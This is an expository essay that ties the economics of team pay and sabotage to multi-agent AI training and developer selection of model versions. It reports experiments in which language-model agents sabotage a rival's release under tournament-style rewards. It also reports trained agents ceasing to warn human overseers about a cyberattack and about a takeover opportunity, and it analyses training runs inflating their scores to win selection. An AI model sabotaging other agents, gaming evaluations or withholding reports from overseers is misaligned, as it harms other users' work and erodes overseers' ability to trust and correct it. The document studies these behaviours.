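When nobody can observe what each worker does, equal sharing produces weak effort. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, asked whether another way of dividing the output could avoid this. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof that none can if the team always divides exactly what it earns. For effort to be efficient, each worker must receive the full value of any extra unit they produce, so two workers would together have to receive 2 for every extra 1 the team earned.

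Holmström's remedy was to bring in an outsider who doesn't always pay out everything. In the example, efficient effort is 1 each, which produces 2. Suppose the owner pays each worker 1 if output reaches 2, and otherwise keeps it all. A worker who expects the other to put in 1 gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 by doing the same, and at best nothing by doing less. The workers couldn't run this scheme alone, because after a small shortfall they would rather divide 1.9 than throw it away. Holmström concluded that firms in which owners and workers are partly different people have an advantage over partnerships.

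Under this scheme, neither worker will work if each expects the other to do nothing, because producing 2 alone would cost 2 and pay only 1. The owner also gains if the team just misses its target, which creates a temptation much like that of the monitor who can withhold wages. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that the scheme doesn't generally work for people who dislike risk. He proposed a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of the members when output is low. Among contracts that let the team keep all its earnings, it produces efficient effort in the most cases.

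Equal sharing stops sabotage only if workers believe it will last. Bose, Pal and Sappington (2010), in *Equal Pay for Unequal Work*, point out that a worker may sabotage teammates to persuade the owner to change the pay scheme in the saboteur's favour. In their model, this motive disappears if the owner commits to paying everyone the same, even when workers differ in ability and contribution.

Tournaments are widely used, but Holmström thought competition between workers was useful only for the information it gives the employer, such as whether a bad result came from slack work or a bad year. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), he describes moving from models of pay for performance to models of whole incentive systems, in which employees have several tasks and firms make wide use of incentives other than money.

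### Sabotage in the laboratory

Sabotage at work is hard to observe, so economists have tried to provoke it in experiments. For *Tournaments and Office Politics* (2007), Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm paid 160 students, in 20 sessions of eight, to prepare real letters for 30 minutes. The students filled in names, printed the letters and addressed the envelopes by hand. Then they counted the envelopes in each other's boxes and rated the quality of one from each box on a scale from 0 to 1. An experimenter did the same. Later, a postal worker with no stake in the results counted and graded everything.

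Some sessions paid $1 for each envelope, adjusted for quality. Others added a $25 bonus for the most productive of the eight students, as judged by the experimenter. In a third kind, the bonus and the pay per envelope depended on the average of the experimenter's and the students' assessments, so a student could improve their chances of winning by marking rivals down. The table gives the average output per student.

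| Pay scheme | Envelopes | Adjusted for quality by the postal worker | Adjusted for quality by the other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Bonus, experimenter's assessment | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Bonus, students' assessments count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The bonus raised output by about an envelope per student, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. When the students' assessments of one another counted, output fell below its level under the piece rate alone. The students marked one another down by two envelopes on average, and their reports were least accurate for rivals who had produced more than they had. If a rival was four envelopes ahead, they reported the lead as about three.

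Output fell because the students produced less, not because anyone destroyed envelopes. Carpenter and colleagues traced the drop to how the students expected their peers to report their work. In the sessions where peers' reports counted, only 60% said they had expected their colleagues to report their output correctly, compared with 88% of all participants. The drop in output disappears when the analysis accounts for these expectations. However, the students answered this question after they had assessed one another, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

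The students also sabotaged their rivals much less than they had reason to. Reporting zero for every rival would have maximized their chance of the bonus, but they reported zero in nine of about 280 assessments, and almost half of their counts were exact. However, they marked rivals down by nearly one envelope even when their assessments had no effect on anyone's pay, so competition alone may make people less generous.

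Even without sabotage, the bonus was expensive. The eight students together produced 9.4 more adjusted envelopes and received about $34 more, so an employer would have profited only if it valued each additional envelope at more than about $3.70. The version Carpenter and colleagues published in 2010 keeps the main conclusion, that tournaments increase effort only when there are no office politics.

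Two studies examined competitive rewards outside the laboratory. Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found that football teams with more to gain from winning put more effort into both scoring and dirty play, but scored no more goals. Teammates shared the reward, so shared pay within a team doesn't stop its members from harming rival teams. A survey of Australian manufacturing found that workers helped one another less where promotion brought larger rewards.

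Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, studied repeated laboratory tournaments in which a principal acted as employer and agents acted as workers. Wider pay gaps led to more effort and more sabotage, as Lazear's theory predicts. Agents also worked harder in return for higher wages. When the principal and agents could talk, they sometimes curbed sabotage by agreeing on more equal prizes and higher output.

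They found that people sabotaged less when the instructions called it "sabotage". The word did not change anyone's payoff, so some of the restraint must come from how people see what they are doing. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) surveyed the literature in *Sabotage in Contests* and found that most sabotage targets the ablest contestant and that the mere possibility of sabotage reduces productive effort. The envelope experiment shows both patterns.

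### Fruit pickers who stopped competing

Workers can also respond to tournament-like pay by agreeing not to compete, a possibility that Lazear and Rosen ruled out by assumption. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, used a fruit farm's personnel records to compare a piece rate with a scheme that based each picker's pay on their productivity relative to the group's average.

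The ratio of a picker's output to the average corresponds to z/Z in Frank's model. Suppose each picker's pay is 10 times that ratio. If ten pickers each pick 10 kilos, they each earn 10. If one of them picks 20 kilos, the average rises to 11, so that picker earns 18.2 and the others earn 9.1. If they all pick 20 kilos, they each earn 10 again for twice the work. The pickers would be better off if they all held back, but each can earn more by picking more.

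Workers held back under relative pay. The average worker was at least 50% more productive under the piece rate, and workers held back more when their friends worked alongside them. They slowed down only when they could watch one another. Bandiera and colleagues concluded that the motive was not pure altruism, because someone who simply cared about colleagues would have slowed down even when nobody could see.

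The pickers restrained a form of competition that hurt them all. This looks like policing, although the records don't show how workers dealt with someone who picked too fast. For the farm, however, competitive pay led to a slower harvest.

### Team pay in a factory and in shops

Field studies have found moderate gains from team pay, despite the incentive to free ride. Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan (2003), in *Team incentives and worker heterogeneity*, followed a garment plant that moved over three years from individual to group piece rates. Productivity rose by 14% on average for workers who joined teams. The earliest teams gained the most, and the gains shrank as more workers joined teams.

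The most productive workers tended to join teams first, even though many of them lost earnings by doing so, so they seem to have valued something about teamwork besides the money. Among teams with the same average ability, those whose members differed more in ability produced more, perhaps because the strong members taught the weak ones or bargained with them for more effort. These results fit the idea that teams draw on skills that individual work leaves unused, which in the worked example means that a worker gives up little by helping. But the workers who chose to join may have been the ones who would gain most, so a plant that put everyone in teams at once might see a much smaller improvement.

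A randomized experiment avoids that problem. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2017) gave a team bonus to randomly selected shops in a German bakery chain with 193 shops and about 1,300 employees. Sales and the number of customers both rose by 3%. Each dollar of bonus brought in $3.80 in sales and $2.10 in profit, and wages rose by 2.2%. When the chain later gave the bonus to all its shops, sales in the other shops caught up.

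With about seven people to a shop, each received only a small part of what their own extra effort earned. Friebel and colleagues found little sign that peer pressure overcame free riding. They attributed much of the effect to complementary effort, where one person's work makes another's more productive. An assistant who serves faster achieves little if nobody has baked enough bread, so each worker has more reason to work hard when the others do. The study measured the shops' sales, so it doesn't directly show whether colleagues treated one another better.

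Shared pay may also influence people through guilt. *Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers* (Freeman, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared equal sharing, a piece rate and a winner-takes-all scheme in an experiment on teams whose members work separately. Teams that shared equally produced the most, contrary to the standard theory. Freeman and colleagues traced the difference to the less able members, and suggested that they worked harder to avoid the guilt of living off the others. Participants still preferred the piece rate when asked to choose a scheme, but equal sharing became more popular when the team had to reach a threshold.

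Equal sharing's advantage over the tournament is more secure than its advantage over the piece rate, since a 2022 version of the study reported similar productivity under equal sharing and the piece rate. The finding about less able members agrees with a concern in Ashraf and Bandiera's (2018) review of social incentives in organizations. They note that incentives that create inequality among colleagues may discourage the least productive and reduce their productivity further. But they also report that financial incentives can stop bosses from favouring their own friends at the organization's expense.

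### How far the parallel with evolution holds

The math of pay matches the math of natural selection in two ways. When n workers share output equally, each keeps 1/n of any extra output they produce, and 1/n is also the relatedness in a group of n strangers. A tournament inside a firm is like a population in which individuals ultimately compete only with members of their own group. Cooperation disappears in Frank's model when competition is this local.

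Selection takes generations to respond to the damage that competition does, but people can react to harm they only expect. The students who prepared letters cut their effort before anyone had marked them down, if their own account of what they expected is right. People can therefore lose the benefits of cooperation through suspicion alone, and they can sometimes keep them through an agreement or even a change of name. The workers in the garment plant may also have accepted lower earnings because they liked working in teams, which has no equivalent among genes.

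Workers can also leave their group, which a chromosome or a liver cell can't do. *The Firm As A Subeconomy* (Holmström, 1999) treats a firm as a miniature economy whose chief executive sets the rules, and regards the right to leave as both an incentive and a check on the abuse of that power. Lazear and Rosen showed that an employer who sets too wide a gap between prizes loses workers to rivals. Natural selection also acts against groups that waste their output on internal conflict, but it works through the failure of the whole group, while a single worker can resign.

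Workers can choose their employer, which creates a problem that doesn't arise among genes. Lazear and Rosen found that when workers know their own ability and employers don't, less able workers want to join the same tournaments as the most able because the prizes are better. Employers then can't sort workers by pay alone and have to rely on credentials and past performance. Team pay may have the opposite problem if the most able workers leave rather than share with the rest. In the garment plant, the most able workers joined the teams instead, but joining was voluntary.

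The most important difference between Frank's models and a firm is who benefits from the group's output. In the models, the output is the members' own reproduction, so they all benefit from anything that stops them wasting it. In a firm, much of the output belongs to the owner, and the workers may share an interest in producing less. The fruit pickers cooperated to make their day easier, and the farm produced at least a third less than under the piece rate.

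## Do learning agents cooperate when their rewards are shared?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher reward. Agents that learn in the same environment can run into the herders' problem. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained groups of agents to collect apples from patches that grow back only while some apples remain. The apples lasted in every training run with two to four agents, but groups of five to seven learned to strip the patches, after which nothing grew and all the agents received less reward.

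A designer can change agents' incentives more easily than an employer can change workers', because a reward is only a number in a program. Reward sharing gives each agent a mixture of its own earnings and the group's:

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

Here ρ is the agent's own reward, ρ̄ is the group's average reward, and τ runs from 0 (each agent keeps its own reward) to 1 (every agent receives the average). OpenAI used this formula for a team of five agents playing the video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls τ "team spirit".

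In a simple prisoner's dilemma, cooperating becomes the better choice for each agent, whatever the other does, once more than half of their rewards are shared. The two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Without sharing, defecting gives an agent 1 more than cooperating in either case. Now suppose a fraction τ of each reward is pooled and split equally. Against a cooperator, defecting gives 4(1 − τ) + 2τ = 4 − 2τ, which is less than the 3 from cooperating when τ exceeds one half. Against a defector, cooperating gives 2τ and defecting gives 1, so the threshold is again one half.

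At τ = ½, each agent keeps three quarters of its own reward and receives a quarter of its partner's. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) measures how hard a dilemma is by the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while cooperation remains their best choice. Large groups often have to share more. In Fehr and Gächter's game, before sharing, a player who contributes 1 unit loses 0.6 and raises the average of the four players by 0.15, so contributing benefits the player only when τ exceeds 0.8. If the same total return were split among ten players, τ would have to exceed about 0.93.

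Learning agents show a similar threshold. In a seven-agent game from the 2025 paper, Willis and colleagues started with agents that had learned to be selfish and gradually made them share more. When each agent kept 33% of its own reward, the group's total averaged 295 and varied widely between runs. At 29% the average was 540, and it stayed above 500 when the agents shared still more. The change came between τ values of about 0.78 and 0.82. An agent that keeps 29% still gives its own reward 2.5 times the weight of any other agent's, so these agents learned to cooperate while their prospects were still far from equal.

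### Why full sharing is hard to learn from

When τ is 1, no agent can gain at another's expense. Full reward sharing averages agents' costs as well as their output, whereas Holmström's teams share only output. So in principle, no agent has a reason to free ride, however large the group.

But agents have to discover this by trial and error, and the average makes it hard to tell what each of them contributed. Suppose five agents' earnings fluctuate independently, and one of them finds an action that raises its own earnings. The average rises by only a fifth as much, while its fluctuations are about 45% as large as those in a single agent's earnings. The agent therefore needs about five times as many trials to notice the improvement as it would if it were rewarded with its own earnings. In a group of a hundred, it would need about a hundred times as many.

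A team reward can also reinforce the wrong behaviour. If an agent happens to stand still while a teammate scores, it becomes more likely to stand still again. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) reports such spurious rewards and a "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent becomes active and another does little. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that once one agent has learned something useful, the other's experiments can get in its way and lower the reward for both, so the other stops experimenting.

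The lazy agent gains nothing by slacking and would earn more if it found something useful to do, whereas a worker who shares output equally with others may be better off resting.

OpenAI's Dota 2 developers aimed for full reward sharing but found that less sharing (a lower τ) helped early in training by giving each agent a clearer signal about its own part in a fight. The agents still competed as a team, because the developers subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each agent's reward.

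### Estimating each agent's contribution

Instead of lowering τ, a designer can estimate how much each agent contributed to the team's reward, which is called credit assignment. Sunehag and colleagues trained a network to express the expected team reward as a sum of one value per agent. Each agent then chooses the action that maximizes its own value. This works well when contributions add up, but not when, for example, a load moves only if two agents lift it together. *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes a later method, QMIX, that lets the values combine in more complicated ways, provided that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's.

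Other methods credit each agent with the difference between what the team achieved and what it would have achieved without that agent. Suppose agent A alone would produce 4, agent B alone would produce 2, and together they produce 10. Removing A loses 8 and removing B loses 6, so the two credits add up to 14. A team of workers that divides exactly what it earns couldn't pay this much, which is why Holmström's solution needed an outsider. Rewards in a program don't have to come out of the output, so a trainer can credit both agents in full.

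The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, makes the credits add up to the actual output. Each agent's credit is the average of what it adds across every order in which the team could assemble. A adds 4 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so it gets 6, and B gets 4. Exact calculation requires the output of every possible smaller team, about a thousand for ten agents and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists as an open question whether approximations remain practical for teams of a hundred or more.

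Recent methods also use a language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and can follow written instructions, to assign credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes one method in which the model reads everything the agents did and assesses each one's contribution, and another in which it writes the program that calculates the credits.

Individual credit of this kind doesn't have to bring back competition within the team. An agent that takes something from a teammate adds nothing to the total, so an accurate estimate gives it no credit. Inaccurate estimates could bring competition back, because an agent that can make its own work look more important, or a teammate's look less important, is in the same position as the students who marked down one another's envelopes.

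### Rewards that penalize inequality

Reward sharing ties agents to the group's average, but a designer can also make them respond to differences between themselves and others. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed for people. In a group of N agents, agent i receives

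U_i = r_i − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

where each sum runs over the other agents. The α term lowers an agent's reward when others earn more than it does, and the β term lowers it when others earn less. Hughes and colleagues compare these to envy and guilt. If three agents earn 5, 3 and 1, and α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, the middle agent loses 0.5 for being behind one neighbour and 0.2 for being ahead of the other, and receives 2.3 instead of 3.

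In the prisoner's dilemma above, guilt leads an agent to cooperate only if the other agent does. Defecting against a cooperator gives 4 − 4β, which is less than the 3 from cooperating when β exceeds a quarter. But against a defector, cooperating gives −4α, while defecting gives 1. Mutual defection therefore remains stable, whereas enough reward sharing eliminates it.

Hughes and colleagues tested the formula on groups of five agents in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if the agents remove waste from a separate body of water, but cleaning earns nothing, so each agent does better by picking apples while others clean. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby and never return to an area stripped bare. In both games an agent could fine another, which reduced its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50. Agents without the extra terms did badly in both games.

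The rewards in these games arrive at different times, so the formula compares running totals that gradually fade. A small β can then have a large effect. Suppose the totals fade by 2.5% per step and β is 0.05, the value that worked best. If one agent eats an apple and the others eat none, its penalty adds up to about 40 × 0.05 = 2 over time, twice the apple's reward of 1.

In Cleanup, guilt led two of the five agents to clean regularly, and the group collected many apples. Envy didn't help there, because fining a neighbour doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, even when all five agents had it, but a single envious agent could keep the others from overharvesting by fining them.

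That agent is policing in Frank's sense, and the extra term rewards it for the effort, because each fine brings a richer neighbour closer to its own level. But the fines used up a large part of the group's gains.

Agents with guilt wasted nothing on fines, but guilt worked only when a large proportion of the group had it. An agent without guilt could leave the cleaning to the others, who had no effective way to stop it. Self-restraint has the same weakness when an unrelated newcomer joins a group.

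Both terms worked partly by making the consequences of selfish behavior immediate. An agent that strips the trees is rewarded at once, but the damage appears only later, when the agent can no longer tell what caused it. The extra terms immediately penalize the selfish agent or lead others to fine it. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the extra reward, its benefit disappeared.

### Letting selection choose the rewards

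Hughes and colleagues wrote the extra reward by hand. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2018), Wang, Hughes and colleagues let it evolve in versions of the same two games. Each agent had a policy network, which chose its actions, and a small reward network, which turned all the players' recent earnings into an extra reward. The policy network learned from the sum of the extra reward and the apples the agent collected. From time to time, the program replaced the less successful networks with copies of the more successful ones, making small random changes to the copies.

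When each agent had its own reward network and the program selected agents on their own earnings, groups did no better in Cleanup than groups without reward networks, which earned nothing, and only moderately better in Harvest. A reward network that led its agent to clean also made that agent earn less than its neighbours, so selection removed the network.

Two changes made cooperation evolve. In the first, the program ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped similar ones together, which created the correlation that comes from kinship in Frank's model. Groups then did very well, but only if the agents also had reward networks. This method needs a reliable signal of who is cooperative. The experimenters could read that signal directly from the game, but agents usually can't.

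The second change was a form of group selection. All five players in a game received the same reward network. The program copied reward networks according to the group's total earnings, but still copied policy networks according to each player's own earnings. Even with players matched at random, groups did as well as they had with the sorting or the handwritten formula.

Because each group shared one reward network, reward networks did not compete within groups, even though the policies still did. A shared network could spread only by making the whole group more productive. What to reward during learning and what to copy afterwards were also separate choices in the program, a distinction that matters when developers decide which AI behaviours to carry forward.

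In Cleanup, the evolved network simply rewarded an agent when others earned apples, which is a version of reward sharing. The Harvest network was more complex, perhaps because it also had to discourage others from overharvesting. Wang and colleagues assumed that every agent knew exactly what the others earned, and warned that real systems usually lack this information.

### Language models with shared or competing goals

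These early studies trained small networks from scratch on simple games. Since 2025, more experiments have used language models, which can respond to incentives merely described in their instructions.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, based one such experiment on Holmström's problem of teams. An agent can earn 0.35 by answering a question of its own. Or it can give that up and pay a query cost k to uncover a hazard that threatens its partner. If it does, the pair earns a bonus of 1, of which the agent receives a share α. Helping pays the agent only if

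α > 0.35 + k

When k is 0.10, helping leaves the agent worse off if it gets less than 45% of the bonus, even though the pair still benefits.

Several models followed this boundary closely. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below the boundary and always helped when it was just above. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra went from helping in 0 of 405 decisions to 404 of 405, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 went from 14.8% to 100%. These models helped a teammate about as much as their own payoff justified, as the standard theory of teams predicts for workers.

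Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping didn't give it the higher payoff, although it correctly identified which option did. Its explanations sometimes gave priority to protecting the partner. But its generosity depended on the setting. In a version where both agents chose freely, its rate of helping fell from 55.6% when the query was free to zero when it cost 0.40. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) also found that language models took others' payoffs into account without being told to. It describes their choices with a weight much like τ, which tends towards 1 when the agents are in similar positions.

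Competition can lead language models to sabotage one another. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, gave two copies of the same model the task of preparing separate software releases on a shared system. The system let each agent cancel or restart the other's work, although its instructions assigned it only its own. An agent's reward was

R = (1 − λ)S + λ[50 + (S − S′)/2]

where S is its own score and S′ is its rival's. When λ is 0, only its own score matters. When λ is 1, only the difference matters, as in a tournament. An agent that is about to fail while its rival scores 100 gets nothing either way, but when λ is 1, it can raise its reward to 50 by ruining the rival's release.

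Each condition had 52 episodes. In the conditions below, the agent's instructions listed interfering with the rival as a possible action. The table gives the number of episodes with interference.

| Model | Own score, effect not explained | Score difference, effect not explained | Own score, effect explained | Score difference, effect explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 20 | 3 | 52 |
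| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 48 |

Competition alone clearly increased sabotage only for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increases for the other two models were small enough to be due to chance. Explaining how sabotage would affect the payoff increased it sharply in all three. When the instructions did not list sabotage as an action, none of the models tried it, even though they could have, whereas human workers usually know how to hurt a colleague without being told.

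Sabotage also depends on the model. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, interfered in none of 100 episodes in which the older models usually did. All the agents that interfered were already losing, and the design always left a legitimate way to succeed, so the experiment measures a tendency under pressure, not how often sabotage would occur in ordinary use.

Agents may cooperate less simply because they can see how well others are doing. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied agents that lost nothing by sending one another information, and many still failed to send it. Rewarding them for sharing helped some models. Two smaller models also improved when they could no longer see what the others earned, which suggests that comparison had made them competitive. Hiding earnings can hurt stronger models, which use that information to coordinate.

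Competition between groups can promote cooperation within them, as it does in Boyd and colleagues' models of punishment. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) had agents play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in groups. Two of its three models sustained cooperation better when their groups were competing. The third was more cooperative overall, possibly because it understood the game less well.

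### Punishment among language models

Language models do not respond to punishment as reliably as people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) repeated a public-goods experiment with language models of several sizes in place of people. The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens, but lowered the models' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32. The models also punished high contributors more than low ones, so punishment gave them no reason to contribute. Models that had been punished were no more likely to punish others in the next round, so they weren't taking revenge. A program converted the models' punishments from free text into numbers, which may have introduced errors.

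*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) offered language models both punishment and reward in a public-goods game. It mainly found that models trained to reason at length before answering become free riders. Longer reasoning can help a model work out that contributing nothing earns the most in a single round of the game.

In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents competed for points by choosing posts for online forums, which removed some of the harmful ones. The agents that chose the fewest harmful posts finished at the top, and nine of the ten would have scored higher without choosing any, so the ranking didn't reward harmful behaviour. Agents chose harmful posts 63.3% of the time after a removal and 34.5% of the time after a round without one. Agents that often choose harmful posts also have more posts removed, so this difference doesn't show that removal made them worse, but it does suggest that removal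 failed to stop them.

### Training language models together

A model that has trained on a payoff many times may behave differently from one that has read about it once. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models on their individual rewards in two-player social dilemmas. The models tended to cooperate at first, but standard reinforcement learning made them opportunistic enough to exploit even advanced models. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment, which accounts for how one agent's behaviour influences the other's learning, earned higher joint payoffs in three such games and still resisted exploitation by greedy agents.

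Shared reward brings back the problem of lazy agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* notes that a shared reward gives agents that say almost nothing the same credit as the rest. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) calls lazy agents a persistent challenge and describes methods that measure how much an agent's message changes what the others do next. Some developers avoid the problem by training only the agent that assigns the work.

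In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a language model to work as an organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others as specialists, and the copies send one another messages and share files. Training gives every copy the same reward for the organisation's result, without estimating each one's contribution. During training, the average score on 16 tests that the model had not trained on rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. With eight specialists, the trained model scored 39.0% on a set of difficult mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for one agent working alone.

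A team of nine agents could thus learn from a shared reward, but this took very large batches of training data. Zarov and colleagues doubt that the method alone would work for hundreds of agents. Much of the team's advantage came from doing more computation. A single agent that could write as much as the whole team achieved about four fifths of the gain, though it took about three times as long.

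The copies all use the same network, so in Frank's terms they are clones. A lazy copy has no separate network that could spread at the expense of the others, and what one copy learns changes them all. The experiment therefore doesn't show how shared reward would affect agents that differ from one another.

Zarov and colleagues also tested whether a model trained this way would cooperate in other situations. In a public-goods game without punishment, agents contributed 49% of their holdings early in training. Contributions rose to 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and ended at about 50%. With punishment, they stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. The earlier models, by contrast, contributed slightly less when punishment was possible, which may be due to differences in the models or in the games. Further training on shared reward can't explain the high contributions with punishment,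 since they were already this high at the first test.

In another game, each of eight agents could either take a guaranteed 4 tokens or join a hunt that paid more but needed six participants. The share who joined the hunt fell from 98% to 56%. The agents' reasoning mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff more often, but it mentioned self-interest no more often than before. They seem to have become more cautious about relying on others, even though their training had rewarded teamwork.

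In a game between two teams, the agents at first spent 56% of their tokens on harming the other team. This share fell to about 2% and later rose to 10–12%. The agents kept most of the tokens they no longer spent on harm or gave them to their own team, and never put more than 1% into a pool that benefited both teams.

Their behaviour towards people outside the organisation changed too. In one scenario, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack. None did, but the share of runs in which an agent reported the attack to the people in charge fell from 77% to zero during training. Reporting also fell in a scenario where the agents could take control from a human committee. In a third scenario, about a falsified safety report, it fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suggest that the agents stopped reporting because nothing in training rewarded it, but they couldn't test this because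 they had no comparison model trained with such a reward.

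## Can AI developers act as the repressing mechanism?

Rewards shape what an AI system learns, but its developer also decides which results of that learning go into the next version. In principle, a developer could use this control to prevent competing versions of a model from gaining at one another's expense, as fair meiosis does for chromosomes. Developers normally use it instead to pick the versions that perform best.

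### Who the members are

Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model, each with slightly different settings, and builds the next model from ten of them. The members are the training runs, which compete for the ten places. The group is all 100 runs, and it succeeds if the next model is good enough for the developer to build further models on. A run's behaviour propagates when the developer copies its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or trains the next model on its answers. The developer is the enforcer. It doesn't compete for a place, so it can repress competition without policing, as Kümmerli and colleagues did for their bacteria.

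Behaviour can also spread without copying. Hendrycks (*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, 2023) points out that developers who train a model from scratch still reuse successful designs, data and training environments. If one of those environments rewards bluffing, every model trained in it may learn to bluff. A developer who copies nothing from a bluffing model but keeps its training environment has not stopped the behaviour from spreading.

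### How a host controls its microbes

In his 2003 article, Frank describes a biological enforcer much like an AI developer. Many insects carry helpful microbes that pass from mother to offspring in the eggs. The microbes compete to get into the eggs, and this competition can harm the host. Frank uses the term domestication for cases where a powerful partner, such as the host, dominates weaker ones, and he distinguishes two methods of control.

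The host can directly block the microbes' competitive behaviour. If they disrupt its development by moving towards places where they can reach its eggs, the host benefits at once from stopping them. Over time, the microbes may also evolve to put less into evading this control and more into the host's success.

The other method is random transmission, which leaves the microbes nothing to gain by fighting. The host gains nothing from it at first, because the microbes take generations to become less competitive. Frank therefore expects selection to favour this method only if groups of hosts compete strongly enough while the microbes are still evolving. Related hosts that share microbes over a long period might meet that condition.

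Early in its development, a host can also set aside a few randomly chosen microbes for its eggs, much as Buss proposed that animals do with their reproductive cells. The other microbes can then spread their genes only by helping the host reproduce, because its eggs carry their relatives. Paul Buchner's 1965 survey of insect microbes reported that many host lineages had come to pass on smaller subsets of their microbes, taken from confined places in the body. Frank calls this evidence anecdotal, and the separation between the microbes that are passed on and the rest isn't clear in every species.

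A developer can use either method. To block competition, it would run each version on an isolated machine, where the version can't touch the others' work or the program that scores them. The developer would benefit immediately, because the scores would be more trustworthy. To randomize, it would draw the ten runs by lot. Unlike an insect, a developer can foresee a delayed benefit, so it doesn't need selection to favour randomizing. But it still has to wait for the benefit, perhaps while competitors pick their best runs and move ahead.

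### Choosing the best is a tournament

Suppose the runs' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds fall between 40 and 60. Suppose also that honest scores measure lasting quality. If the developer takes the ten highest-scoring runs, their average quality is about 67. The developer selects runs to get this 17-point gain.

Before the scores are known, each run has a 10% chance of a place. A run that adds 10 points to its score without being any better raises its chance to about 38%. Lowering every rival's score by 10 would have the same effect, because only relative scores matter. The runs are in the same position as Lazear and Rosen's workers, and the developer has created the competition between them.

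If the developer picks the ten at random, each run has a 10% chance of being picked whatever it does, so a run gains nothing by inflating its own score or hindering others. But the ten then have an average quality of 50, and the next model is no better than the last.

A lottery over the whole set also removes the reward for helping. Fair meiosis aligns chromosomes only because organisms still compete. If the developer has one set of runs and always fills ten places from it, making the set better doesn't help a run's behaviour spread. Harmful behaviour wouldn't spread or disappear.

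As a compromise, the developer could keep the lottery's equal chances within groups but let the groups compete. It could divide the runs into ten teams of ten, score only what each team produces together, and carry forward everyone in the best team. A run that hindered a teammate would lower its own chance of being carried forward. Alternatively, the developer could set a pass mark of 50 and pick ten runs at random from those above it. The table compares these arrangements, using the same bell curve.

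| How the developer chooses ten runs | Average quality of the ten | Chance for a run that inflates its score by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten highest scores | 67 | 38% |
| Lottery among all runs | 50 | 10% |
| Lottery among runs above 50 | 58 | 17% |
| Best of ten random teams | 55 | 16% |
| Best of ten teams, each made of copies of one version | 65 | 34% |

Selecting among random teams gives only a small improvement because their averages differ little. Selecting among teams of copies works almost as well as selecting individuals because all the variation lies between teams. In Frank's model, r is 0.1 for the random teams and 1 for the teams of copies, and the improvement rises with the square root of r. Insects can raise r in a similar way. Frank describes an experiment in which leaf-cutting ants, which farm fungus for food, destroyed some foreign strains that experimenters introduced, apparently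 to keep the crop uniform.

In the last column, a team of copies that all inflate their scores has a 34% chance of winning, almost as high as that of a lone cheat under the first scheme. Equal prospects don't stop teammates from gaining together, either at the developer's expense or by hindering other teams.

If the lottery always has ten places, a run above the pass mark of 50 gains when its rivals fall below it, because fewer runs enter. The developer could remove that incentive by giving every run that passes a fixed one-in-five chance of selection and a fixed weight in the next model, however many others pass. A run would then gain nothing by hindering its rivals or by inflating a score that was already above 50, but a run below the mark would still gain by cheating its way over it.

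Isolating AI systems keeps them from hindering each other with fewer drawbacks than any lottery, and it doesn't reduce how much they improve. Inflated scores are harder to deal with, because the developer can't select for quality without relying on some measure of it. A lottery only reduces the reward for misleading the developer, and only by discarding part of the information in the scores.

### Does natural selection already act on AI?

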